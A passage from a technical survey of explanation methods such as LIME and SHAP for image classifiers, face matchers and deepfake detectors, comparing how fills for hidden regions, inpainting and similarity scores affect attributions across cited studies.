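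Combining part of a normal point near 0 with part of a normal point near 1 produces an outlier, so the marginal fill kept creating the pattern that the detector flags. The same problem may arise with detectors of forged faces, which often check whether the parts of a face belong together. The test somewhat favors the conditional fill, though, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which nobody knows for photographs.

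They also tested two learned approximations on handwritten digits. One generates content for the gap, and the other trains a second network to predict the classifier's output from the visible part, much like FastSHAP's stand-in network. The mean squared error in predicting the classifier's output was 0.045 with marginal fills, 0.026 with generated content and 0.012 with the second network. The conditional average has the smallest possible mean squared error by definition, so these results show how well the approximations work but not that the conditional fill is the right target. The conditional heatmaps followed the pen strokes more clearly, which makes them more plausible. With marginal fills, the network made sensible predictions only when very few pixels were hidden.

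If two classifiers give identical outputs on all realistic images, their conditional explanations are always identical, but their marginal ones can differ because the classifiers may respond differently to spliced images. Frye and colleagues count this against marginal fills. People can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations. But a developer may want to know that two classifiers work differently inside, because the difference could matter when an unusual photograph arrives.

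Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability theory for the conditional fill. If the score of a partly hidden image is meant to be the probability of a class given the visible part, the rules of probability require it to be an average over all the complete images that match the visible part, weighted by how likely each one is. They argue that only the conditional fill is consistent with these rules, and that it allows attributions to be interpreted as the information each region carries. The argument is unlikely to persuade Janzing and colleagues, because someone who only wants to know how the classifier responds to changes in its input doesn't need $v(S)$ to be such a probability.

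Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the two sides are answering different questions. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so the attributions should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a drug response wants to learn about the genes and could use any model that predicts well, so the attributions should be true to the data.

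They ran an experiment for each case. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's features by marginal or conditional attribution, then set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The model's predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for this kind of model a marginal attribution is exactly the change produced by setting a feature to its average. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model tended to rely on only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional attributions spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40.

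An audit of a face classifier is usually closer to the loan case. When the question is whether the classifier uses the backdrop, a conditional fill can give the wrong answer, as it did with the badge. But the objection about unrealistic images still applies, and more strongly than it does to tables of numbers, because neighbouring pixels are so closely related. Choosing sensible regions can make this conflict much less serious. Filling 200 small squares from other photographs produces a collage, but if the two regions are the person and the backdrop, the fill puts the same person in front of a different wall, which looks close to a normal photograph.

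### What networks do with blank patches

The fill used to hide a region can strongly affect a network's output. For one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, the classifier gave the intact picture an 83% probability of "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 39%. When LIME greyed out scattered regions of the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.3%. A surrogate fitted to scores like these would give the background large positive weights.

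In 2022, Jain and colleagues studied this effect by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recording the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more patches were blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, most predictions were unrelated to what was still visible. Replacing the black with a mean colour, a random colour or random pixels gave similar results. Blurring reduced the effect but, as with the birds, people could still roughly identify objects in the blurred images.

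They then ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of top patches over 10,000 images. The ResNet-50 lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would. Some of the disagreement may have been sampling noise, because 1,000 copies are not many for a photograph with 196 patches, but a user who switched from black to red could still expect a very different explanation.

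The top-k ablation test, a common check on explanations, also failed. It removes the highest-ranked patches and counts how often the predicted class changes. Jain and colleagues applied it to four explanations of each image: one for ResNet-50, one for a ResNet-50 trained from a different random seed, one for a vision transformer, and a random ranking. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. Black patches disrupted predictions so much, wherever they were placed, that the test could not distinguish a good ranking from a bad one, so the result does not prove that the LIME explanation was no better than a random one.

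### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

With a vision transformer, as in ViT Shapley, the user doesn't need a fill. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the program can delete the hidden patches' tokens and run the network on the rest. If a region has an irregular outline, Jain and colleagues drop every token that it touches, which removes slightly more than the region.

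When tokens were dropped, the vision transformer kept its original prediction much longer than ResNet-50 did, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The flatworm image was classified as either a flatworm or a sea slug. In a separate test on over 21,000 photographs containing people, removing the people changed the transformer's predictions for other objects less than it changed ResNet-50's. The ablation test also worked, with LIME's explanation of the transformer doing best, the explanation of a transformer trained from another seed coming second, and random rankings having little effect.

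LIME's explanations of the transformer also agreed perfectly across all eight colours, which was inevitable because dropping tokens doesn't involve a colour. Part of the improvement came from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out patches was already much less affected than ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens helped further.

It's less clear whether a transformer can handle missing patches without further training. In Jain and colleagues' tests, retraining on images with half the patches missing made a large difference to ResNet-50 but hardly any to their transformer. ViT Shapley's developers, however, found that their classifiers needed fine-tuning first. It's therefore worth checking the classifier's accuracy with half of the tokens missing before relying on this method. The method also requires access to the network's internals.

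### Generating the missing content

For other classifiers, an inpainting network can replace the hidden region with generated content that matches its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G differs from LIME only in its fill, which the inpainting network DeepFill generates.

They found that the grey copies in ordinary LIME had the problem that Jain and colleagues later described. The classifier assigned about a fifth of 100,000 grey copies, made from 200 photographs, to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. Its predictions for LIME-G's copies were spread almost evenly over the classes.

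LIME-G's explanations were also slightly better on two of three tests. When the most important pixels were removed first, the class probability averaged 0.117 with LIME-G and 0.136 with LIME (lower is better). Boxes drawn around the highlighted area missed the object in 26.6% of images with LIME-G and 28.1% with LIME. The two methods scored about the same on the third test, the saliency metric.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, July 2026) repeats the idea with a better inpainting network, LaMa, and calls the method LILI. The paper begins with a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "band-aid". Lindl and colleagues ran LIME on it with eight fixed fills, including black and the mean colours of the region, the image and the neighbouring regions. None of these explanations ranked the band-aid first, but LILI's did. A fixed fill may have been too close to the band-aid's colour,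 or the outline of the filled region may still have suggested its shape. This is a single photograph, chosen because default LIME fails on it, and the evidence that the network relied on the band-aid is a map of the network's gradients. The example shows that trying more colours doesn't always solve the problem, but it doesn't show how often inpainting does.

They also compared LIME, LIME-G and LILI on larger sets of ImageNet photographs.

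| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | region mean | DeepFill | LaMa |
| Distance from real images (FID) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, best setting | −1.625 | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Repeatability | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a network's internal activity on two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. Here the sets were 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 altered copies. The network was InceptionV3, the same classifier that LIME was explaining, so the FID values are a fairly direct measure of how unusual the copies were for it.

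LILI's copies were by far the closest to real photographs. LIME-G's were further from real photographs than LIME's, which fill hidden regions with flat colour, even though LIME-G is meant to make the copies realistic. DeepFill may have had too little of the image to work with. It does well when replacing one bird against a visible background, but a typical LIME copy has about half its regions missing. Agarwal and Nguyen had already noticed that when only the bird was visible, DeepFill filled the background with bits of feather and beak.

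For the saliency metric, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted area, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it. If the rectangle covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the class gets a probability of $p$, the result is

$$\log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p,$$

so small rectangles with high probabilities give low values, which count as better. The gap of 0.19 between LILI and LIME is what one would get from a rectangle about 17% smaller with the same probability. It's a modest gain, given that the results for individual images varied much more than this. It also depends on the settings, and at one of the four that Lindl and colleagues tried, LIME-G did better than LILI. Finally, the metric favours compact highlights around a recognisable object, so it would penalise a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the whole background.

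### Two opposite results on repeatability

LIME-G was the least repeatable method by a clear margin, measured by the agreement between the top-ten rankings from ten runs. But in 2019 Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME-G more repeatable than LIME on all three of their measures, using five runs on each of 1,000 images.

The fill used in the LIME runs probably explains much of the difference. Agarwal and Nguyen describe LIME's fill as grey, and report that many grey-filled copies got probabilities near zero whichever regions were hidden. When the probabilities barely vary, the regression mostly fits noise, and the heatmap changes with the random seed. In one photograph of a dog, the inpainted copies kept high probabilities unless the dog's eye was missing, so LIME-G highlighted the eye every time. Lindl and colleagues filled each region with its mean colour, which often leaves an image recognisable.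 LIME's regression was then fitted to more informative probabilities, and LIME-G no longer had an advantage.

Other differences may have contributed. Agarwal and Nguyen used 500 copies per run and compared whole heatmaps, while Lindl and colleagues used LIME's default settings, normally 1,000 copies, and compared only the top ten regions. Lindl and colleagues also let LIME-G's inpainting extend five pixels beyond each hidden region, which the original method didn't do. Even in the 2019 results, LIME-G was more repeatable on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, but LIME was more repeatable on most birds and medium-sized objects. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't known which method is more repeatable in general.

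Lindl and colleagues offer two reasons why inpainting might reduce repeatability. Inpainting fills a hidden region differently depending on which other regions are hidden, so the score varies more from copy to copy than with a fixed fill, which looks the same every time. Extending the inpainted area beyond the hidden region also alters the edges of its neighbours.

### When inpainting restores the object

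An inpainting network can also put back the object that the user wanted to remove. In one photograph, Lindl and colleagues hid a region that covered most of three rose hips but left slivers of fruit around the edge. LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from these slivers so well that the classifier's confidence stayed high, and LIME would have assigned the region little importance. When the inpainted area was extended by eight pixels to cover the slivers, LaMa generated background instead and the confidence dropped sharply.

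A wider margin can't prevent every case of this. If someone hides one eye in a photograph of a face, any good inpainting network will generate another, because almost every face with one visible eye has two. The score barely changes, so the hidden eye gets little credit. This is correct by the conditional standard, since the rest of the face already implied an eye, but it is a mistake by the standard of Janzing and colleagues, because the classifier may well depend on that eye's pixels. The same is true of the rose hips. The slivers were evidence of fruit, and extending the inpainted area deliberately discards that evidence.

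Inpainting also only roughly approximates the conditional fill, because LaMa generates a single version of the gap while the conditional fill averages over everything that might be there. Suppose a classifier scores a face 0.9 if it is smiling and 0.1 if it is not, and the visible part gives no clue about the mouth. The conditional average is 0.5, but a single inpainted mouth gives roughly 0.9 or 0.1, and the explanation uses that guess as the neutral case. LaMa's developers trained it on photographs of places and of celebrities' faces, so the features it generates may be closer to a celebrity's than to those of the people a biometric system usually handles.

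### Checking the fill before trusting the explanation

Two quick checks can catch most of these problems. The user can look at about twenty altered copies to see whether hidden objects are still recognisable, either because the fill resembles them or because the inpainting network has put them back. The user can also list the classifier's top prediction for every copy. If "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze" keeps appearing for photographs of dogs, the classifier is responding to the fill.

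A stronger check is to run the explanation with two very different fills, such as black and inpainting. Black patches can make unimportant regions look important, while inpainting can make important regions look unimportant. If the backdrop of an employee's photograph gets a high attribution with black and almost none with inpainting, the user can replace the backdrop with several real ones from other photographs and see whether the classifier's score changes.

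Anyone who publishes an explanation should describe the fill in enough detail for others to reproduce it. For a colour, they should give the value and state whether it was applied before or after preprocessing the image. For a marginal fill, they should give the source and number of the background images and state whether the same image was used to fill all the hidden regions. For inpainting, they should give the network, its version and how many pixels the inpainted area extended beyond the hidden region.

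## Explaining a face match

A face matcher has no class for LIME or SHAP to explain, because a border gate has to compare travellers who were never in the training data. Developers therefore remove the network's final classification layer and use the output of an earlier one as the embedding. If photographs A and B have embeddings $a$ and $b$, the score is usually their cosine similarity,

$$s(A, B) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert},$$

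which ranges from −1 to 1. As *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) explains, two photographs of the same person should score close to 1, and photographs of different people should score below a threshold set in advance.

The threshold turns the similarity into a decision. A similarity of 0.47 is a match at a threshold of 0.40 and a non-match at 0.50. The attributions are the same in both cases, because subtracting a fixed threshold from every score doesn't change the differences between scores. The attributions can show which regions raise or lower the similarity, but the reader also needs the threshold to know whether a region's effect was large enough to change the decision.

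### Four possible scores

With two photographs, the user also has to choose which one to alter. In the table, $A_S$ is photograph A with only the regions in $S$ visible.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity probability | $p(\text{person} \mid A_S)$ | Which regions lead the network to choose this person from a fixed list? |
| Self-similarity | $s(A_S, A)$ | Which regions affect A's embedding most? |
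| Pair similarity, one image altered | $s(A_S, B)$ | Which regions of A make it similar to B? |
| Pair similarity, both images altered | $s(A_S, B_S)$ | How does the similarity change when both faces lose the same feature? |

Identity probability only works for people the network has learned as classes. Self-similarity works for anyone, but it does not depend on B. Suppose A shows a man with glasses and B shows him without them, and the embeddings have only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) for A and (1, 0) for B. Hiding the glasses changes A's embedding to (1, 0), and hiding the mouth changes it to (0.6, 0.8).

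| Version of A | Similarity to the original A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| glasses hidden | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| mouth hidden | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The glasses matter five times as much as the mouth when measured by self-similarity, but they count against the match, while the mouth supports it. Self-similarity can't show this difference because it starts at its maximum of 1, so hiding part of the intact photograph can never raise it.

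Altering both images creates a different problem, because hiding every region with a black fill makes them identical, with a similarity of 1. The Shapley values then add up to $s(A, B) - 1$, which is −0.06 for a convincing match with a similarity of 0.94. Hiding a single region in both images may have a milder effect of the same kind, since they then share a black patch.

The third score is the most useful for most disputed matches. The user can alter A while leaving B intact, then do the reverse, because altering a feature may affect the similarity in one photograph but not in the other. In a database search, users often want to know why the system ranked B above another candidate, C. The score to explain is then $s(A_S, B) - s(A_S, C)$, and by linearity each feature's Shapley value is its value for the pair (A, B) minus its value for (A, C).

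### What moves a face's embedding

*An Explainable Model-Agnostic Algorithm for CNN-based Biometrics Verification* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2023) adapts LIME to verification by using self-similarity, the similarity between the embedding of the original image and that of an altered copy. The method divides each face into 75 superpixels and makes 1,000 altered copies, blacking out each superpixel with a probability of 60%, so a typical copy shows about 30. It then fits the surrogate to the similarity scores.

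Researchers tested two networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, on photographs of celebrities from VGGFace2. On average, the heatmaps were strongest on the nose and between the eyes, and weaker on the eyes and mouth. Most of the face scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they took as a sign that most of the face had a non-negligible influence. But they had rescaled each heatmap to that range, so 0.4 could represent a large change in similarity or a tiny one.

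They could also run ordinary LIME on the identity probability for people in the training set. The average heatmaps from the two scores highlighted the same regions. This supports the general pattern, but averages over thousands of faces can agree even when the heatmaps for individual faces do not.

The heatmaps were checked by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Removing 1.6 to 1.8% of the pixels raised it from 3.75% to 5.61% for MobileNetV2 and from 3.84% to 5.17% for ResNet50. Removing every pixel that scored above 0.5, on average less than 10% of the image, roughly tripled the error rate. Removing the same number of random pixels raised it less.

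The highlighted pixels therefore matter more than randomly scattered ones, but that is a fairly easy test to pass. In a 113-by-113 image, 1.7% is about 217 pixels. Scattered over the face, they leave every feature recognisable, while a solid patch of that size, about 15 pixels wide, could cover the tip of the nose. A stricter test would remove patches of the same shape from other parts of the face. Removing the same central patch from every photograph would also show whether the individual heatmaps do any better than simply covering the nose.

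The error rate rises when the embeddings become less reliable in any direction, so even a perfect result would show only that these networks rely on the nose in general, not that two particular people matched because their noses were alike.

### Thirteen regions and 512 numbers

*Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-stage method. The first stage ranks facial regions by their general importance to the network, and the second measures how the highest-ranked regions affect the similarity of a particular pair of faces.

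They used facial landmarks to divide each face into 13 regions, including the background. The networks were two versions of FaceNet, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace. An embedding from FaceNet has 512 numbers, and KernelSHAP explained each of them separately. If $\phi_{n,d}$ is the attribution of region $n$ for number $d$, the region's importance is

$$I_n = \sum_{d=1}^{512} |\phi_{n,d}|.$$

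Doh and colleagues ignored the signs because any change to the embedding, up or down, can affect the similarity. That is reasonable for measuring how much a region changes the embedding overall, but the signs are needed to explain a match. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the similarity to a fixed photograph B is $\sum_d a_d b_d$. By linearity, the Shapley value of region $n$ for that similarity is

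$$\sum_{d=1}^{512} b_d\, \phi_{n,d}.$$

The same 512 attributions could therefore have explained the match with B exactly, with no further runs of the network. Suppose again that embeddings have two numbers and that B's is (0.6, 0.8). A region with attributions of 0.4 and −0.3 has an importance of 0.7, but its effects on the similarity, 0.24 and −0.24, cancel out. A region with attributions of 0.2 and 0.2 has an importance of 0.4 but adds 0.28 to the similarity. Taking absolute values also turns sampling errors into importance, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. With 13 regions, these errors can be avoided by running the network on all 8,192 possible sets.

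Next, they ranked the regions in each of 200 photographs and combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position. This discards how much the regions differed and much of the variation between people. If first place earns 12 points and last place earns none, a region that comes first in 80 photographs and last in the other 120, perhaps because it only matters for people with glasses, gets 960 points. A region that always comes seventh gets 1,200. The experiments then used only the top eight regions, so a region could be decisive for 80 people and be missing from their explanations.

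The background ranked first for both networks. It included the hair and ears, which had no regions of their own, so the networks may have been using those instead of the scenery. Its large size may also have raised its rank.

In the second stage, Doh and colleagues hid the same region in both photographs. They labelled the region similar if the similarity fell and dissimilar if it rose. To correct for size, they divided each region's effect by its share of the first image and then by its share of the second. This correction is so strong that an eye covering 2% of each image gets 400 times the weight of a background covering 40%.

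They then scaled the positive and negative contributions separately, so that each group had a total size of 1. If two regions contributed 0.30 and 0.10 and a third contributed −0.001, the map would show 0.75, 0.25 and −1, giving the strongest colour to the region with almost no effect. A reader therefore can't compare the colours for similar and dissimilar regions without the original changes in similarity.

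As a check, Doh and colleagues pasted part of one face onto the other. The similarity rose, and the maps generally marked the pasted area as similar, as they should. Some areas outside the patch, including an eye and a cheek, also changed colour on the maps. Doh and colleagues suggest that the networks process faces as a whole, so changing one feature affects how they respond to the rest. This may be true, but some patches overlapped neighbouring regions, and the test covered only a few examples.

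A follow-up, *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), keeps the low-ranked regions that were previously excluded, but multiplies each region's effect on the pair by a weight based on its general rank, from 13 for the first of 13 regions to 1 for the last. A top-ranked region that changes the similarity by 0.02 therefore scores 0.26, more than the 0.20 scored by a bottom-ranked region that changes it by 0.20. The resulting map combines what matters for most faces with what matters for this pair, and a reader can't separate the two.

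The follow-up also compared LIME with KernelSHAP by hiding regions in order of importance. LIME's order changed the embeddings of 750 images and the similarities of 350 pairs faster than KernelSHAP's did. But the two methods explained different scores. LIME explained the sum of the absolute values in the embedding, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the similarity of those embeddings is zero. The difference in speed may therefore come more from the scores, or from how the rankings carried over to new images, than from the methods themselves.

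### LIME and SHAP against newer methods

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison, with both methods explaining the same network's identity predictions. It uses the insertion and deletion tests, in which higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | CelebA, insertion | CelebA, deletion | VGGFace2, insertion | VGGFace2, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
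| LIME | 0.525 | 0.148 | 0.619 | 0.203 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.525 | 0.141 | 0.613 | 0.212 |
| RISE | 0.570 | 0.144 | 0.653 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.068 | 0.540 | 0.075 |
| LIMA | 0.585 | 0.067 | 0.684 | 0.071 |

LIME and KernelSHAP performed almost equally, and RISE, which only averages scores, matched or beat them on nearly every measure. LIMA, the method the paper introduces, gave the best results. It reveals regions one at a time, choosing each partly by the network's confidence in the result. The insertion test also reveals regions one at a time and records the network's confidence, so LIMA has a built-in advantage on that test.

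All of these scores are for recognising people the network was trained on. There is less evidence on matching pairs of unfamiliar faces. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, adapted LIME and RISE to pairs and found that both highlighted very broad areas of the face. They considered this imprecise and preferred their own method, CorrRISE, which correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) makes the same criticism of LIME. However, a broad heatmap is faithful if the matcher uses most of the face.

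The most recent of these comparisons leaves out LIME and SHAP. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) starts with one photograph of a pair and uses the network's gradients to change its pixels in up to 500 small steps, each of which lowers its similarity to the other photograph. The pixels that change most get the highest attributions. The method requires access to the network's internals.

Zhang and Günther altered one photograph, kept the other fixed, and measured how often the matcher still made the right decision at its original threshold. In comparisons of frontal faces with profiles on their largest network, FAME scored 96.2 on insertion and 55.8 on deletion, while CorrRISE scored 96.1 and 56.3. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored much worse, at 85.2 and 74.9. CorrRISE needs only the similarity scores, so an auditor without access to the network could have used it in this test with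 very little loss in score. On unobstructed portraits from another collection, every method scored between 50 and 55 on both measures, so the test barely distinguished them.

They also doubt whether it always makes sense to map dissimilar regions. When two photographs show different people, almost any part of the face could be the "most different", and nobody knows which part a correct map should highlight. They therefore based their evaluation on the maps of similar regions. The same uncertainty makes it hard to explain a false non-match, such as when a gate wrongly rejects a traveller.

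### A test with partly known answers

One way around this difficulty is to create errors with a known cause. Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* with Patch-LFW, a modified version of a collection of face pairs, Labeled Faces in the Wild. The four networks they tested had equal error rates of 0.5% or less on the original pairs, so few errors would come from anything other than the modifications.

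Twenty-seven small squares, each 16 pixels wide, were pasted at random positions on one photograph of every pair. When a pair showed the same person, the squares came from someone else's face, to cause a false non-match. When a pair showed different people, the squares came from the other photograph, to cause a false match. At the original thresholds, the false match rates rose to between 43% and 66%, and the false non-match rates to between 44% and 65%.

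The test then uses each heatmap to restore the altered image. If the network classifies the altered pair as a match, the program restores the original values of the 5% of pixels that the heatmap marks as most similar. If the network classifies it as a non-match, the program restores the least similar pixels. It repeats this until it has restored the whole image. With a good heatmap, the program restores the pasted squares early, so the errors disappear quickly.

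The table gives the area under the error curve for one of the networks, ArcFace, where lower is better.

| Method | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| xFace (three versions) | 4.58 to 6.86 | 5.31 to 7.83 |
| xSSAB | 8.34 | 12.64 |
| xCos, similarity map | 15.28 | 18.74 |
| Random order | 12.96 | 17.01 |

xFace hides parts of the faces and records the change in similarity, and it did best on all four networks. It needed 2,260 runs of the network and about 12 seconds per pair, while xSSAB, the gradient method that Huber and colleagues introduced, took 0.24 seconds. The similarity map from xCos, an extra module trained to compare faces patch by patch, did worse than restoring pixels in random order. Huber and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. The success of xFace suggests that methods based on hiding regions can do well here, but LIME and SHAP hide many regions at once and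 might not do equally well.

The answers are only partly known because nobody knows which of the 27 squares caused the error. A square with half an eye may be decisive even if a square of forehead skin makes no difference. The squares would cover about 40% of a standard 112-by-112 image, and their hard edges, rather than the other person's features, may cause some false non-matches. Pasting in squares from a different photograph of the same person would help to measure the effect of the edges.

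Huber and colleagues argue that a method able to explain natural errors should also find these artificial ones. If so, failing the test counts against a method, but passing it is weaker evidence in the method's favour, because natural errors usually come from things like age, pose, lighting or family resemblance, which affect the whole face and have no edges to find.

### Building the explanation into the matcher

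Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, avoid the problem of checking a heatmap by designing a matcher whose score is already a sum. Their network processes small overlapping patches of the face separately, and the embedding is the average of the patches' embeddings. If $f_i^A$ is the embedding of patch $i$ in photograph A, and there are $K$ patches, then

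$$s(A, B) = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_i^A \cdot f_j^B,$$

where $c$ scales the result to between −1 and 1. Each term is the exact contribution of one pair of patches, with no hidden regions, fill or sampling. The sum is harder to read than it looks, though. With 33 patches there are 1,089 terms, and only 33 of them compare a patch with the same part of the other face. The rest compare, say, a nose with a cheek.

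Patches a quarter of the image's width gave competitive accuracy, and patches half its width did better than leading conventional matchers. In a related experiment, a network that received only the central patch, half the width of the image, was about as accurate as one that received the whole face. This makes it less surprising that Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues' heatmaps emphasize the nose. But the design only explains matchers built this way, so it can't help someone audit an existing system.

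### Eyes, fingerprints and other traits

*Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez Diaz and colleagues, 2025) applied LIME to periocular recognition, which identifies people by the area around the eye. The researchers tested three networks on 1,718 images of 86 people, taken from 4 to 8 metres away. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the eyelids, the white of the eye and the tear duct, with less weight on the iris and pupil. The researchers concluded that the networks probably relied more on the surroundings of the eye than on the texture of the iris.

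The fill colour may also explain the result. If they blacked out regions, as in their 2023 work on faces, LIME may have underrated the pupil and any dark iris because blacking them out barely changed the image. Repeating the test with a light fill would help settle this.

They also used the heatmaps to explain why combining the networks worked so well. The best single network had an equal error rate of 1.66%, and all three together had 1.31%. The heatmaps for the same image often differed between networks, which fits the idea that the networks use different information. However, they didn't compare repeated LIME runs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the networks and how much from the random seed. They also didn't test whether the heatmaps were faithful.

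There is even less evidence for other traits. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to include papers from 2018 to 2024, covers 81 studies of explainable biometrics, 76.5% of which are about faces. Its table lists four studies of iris recognition, three of fingerprint recognition or fake-fingerprint detection, and one each for ears, signatures, footsteps and heart signals. Most of the iris and fingerprint studies used Grad-CAM or similar heatmaps. LIME appears only twice in the table, once for faces and once for fingerprints photographed with a phone, and the only SHAP method is GradientSHAP, used on heart signals. The table omits the 2023 LIME study of faces and Doh and colleagues' work, but a few missing papers can't explain such a large imbalance.

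Results for faces may not carry over to fingerprints or handwriting. A fingerprint matcher may depend on fine ridge details spread over the whole print, and superpixels that group similar colours will not necessarily follow those details. For handwriting, the tests also need to change. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) alters only the black pixels in its insertion and deletion tests, because most of a page is blank paper and erasing it would change nothing.

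## Explaining detectors of forged and spoofed faces

A deepfake detector often relies on faint traces, such as skin that is slightly too smooth or a blended edge around a swapped face. The fill that LIME or SHAP uses for hidden regions can interfere with these traces. A black patch has hard edges and no skin texture, so it may look like tampering, while a blur can remove the texture that revealed the forgery, so the face may look genuine.

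### When the fill looks like a forgery

Both effects appeared in one detector, XceptionNet. In *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) tested it on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated videos, and it recognised 84% of one type of fake. They used five explanation methods, including LIME, to find the most important 15% of pixels in each fake, then replaced these pixels with black, random values or a blur. Accuracy should have fallen if the explanations were right and the fill was neutral, but it rose above 84% for every method.

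When the fakes were completely blurred, XceptionNet classified all of them as real. On Celeb-DF, another collection of deepfakes, it still recognised 74.82% of the blurred fakes, compared with 80.11% of the intact ones. The same fill can therefore remove the evidence of forgery in one collection but leave most classifications unchanged in another.

This is a particular problem for SHAP, because the regions share the difference between the score for the intact image and the score with everything hidden. Suppose a fake scores 0.95. If the fully blurred version scores 0.05, the regions share 0.90. If it scores 0.90, they share only 0.05, although the detector is just as confident about the intact image.

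The sign of an attribution can also be wrong. Suppose only the mouth is forged and the detector gives the face a score of 0.90 for "fake". Blacking out the mouth removes the forgery, but the patch's hard edges raise the score to 0.95. An attribution based on this change alone would count the mouth as evidence that the face is real.

Some cues cover the whole picture, so no choice of regions can isolate them. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector to recognise AI-generated product photographs on a shopping site. It scored 0.9999 on a test where 1 is perfect, but the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats. Compression leaves traces everywhere, much like the sepia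 tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" example. A heatmap might highlight where these traces are strongest, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the cue was the file format, so converting the files was a much better test.

### What a map for a "real" verdict means

A photograph is fake if any region of it has been forged, so highlighting a few regions can explain a "fake" verdict. Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, consider it odd to explain a "real" verdict the same way, because the reader would expect the whole face to be untouched, not just the highlighted parts.

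An ideal detector would return 1 for "fake" if any visible region contained a trace of forgery and 0 otherwise, ignoring the fill used for hidden regions. On a genuine face it would return 0 for every combination of regions, so every attribution would be zero and the correct map would be blank. Kuturin and colleagues accept this: "An empty map on a real photo is an honest answer." However, a program that stretches every heatmap to the full range of colours can turn tiny sampling errors into bright spots.

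Now suppose the detector classifies any face with a filled region as forged. A genuine face then scores 1 for "real" when nothing is hidden and 0 otherwise. With 50 regions, each gets a Shapley value of 0.02, whatever the face looks like. Actual detectors probably fall between these two cases. A cheek may stand out on a genuine face simply because a black patch there raises the forgery score more than one in dark hair does.

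Explaining the "fake" score is usually clearer, whatever the verdict. If the detector has only two outputs and their probabilities add up to 1, this loses no information, because the attributions for "real" are the same numbers with the opposite sign. The map can show which regions raised the "fake" score of a genuine face that the detector wrongly flagged, or whether the forged region raised the score at all in a forgery it missed.

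### Comparing methods on FaceForensics++

Tsigos and colleagues tested five explanation methods on a detector built from EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network. They used 1,270 images for each of the four forgery types in FaceForensics++. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face, Face2Face transfers another person's expression, and NeuralTextures alters the area around the mouth.

Because of Gowrisankar and Thing's results, the 2024 study avoided black patches and blurs when judging the explanations. It divided each fake into SLIC regions, ranked the regions by attribution, and made small changes to the top one, two or three to try to make the detector accept the face as real. If an explanation has found the most important regions, these changes should sharply lower the detector's accuracy. On DeepFakes images, accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.245 after changes to LIME's top three regions, and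 to 0.450 after changes to SHAP's. The study concluded that LIME was the most suitable method for this detector.

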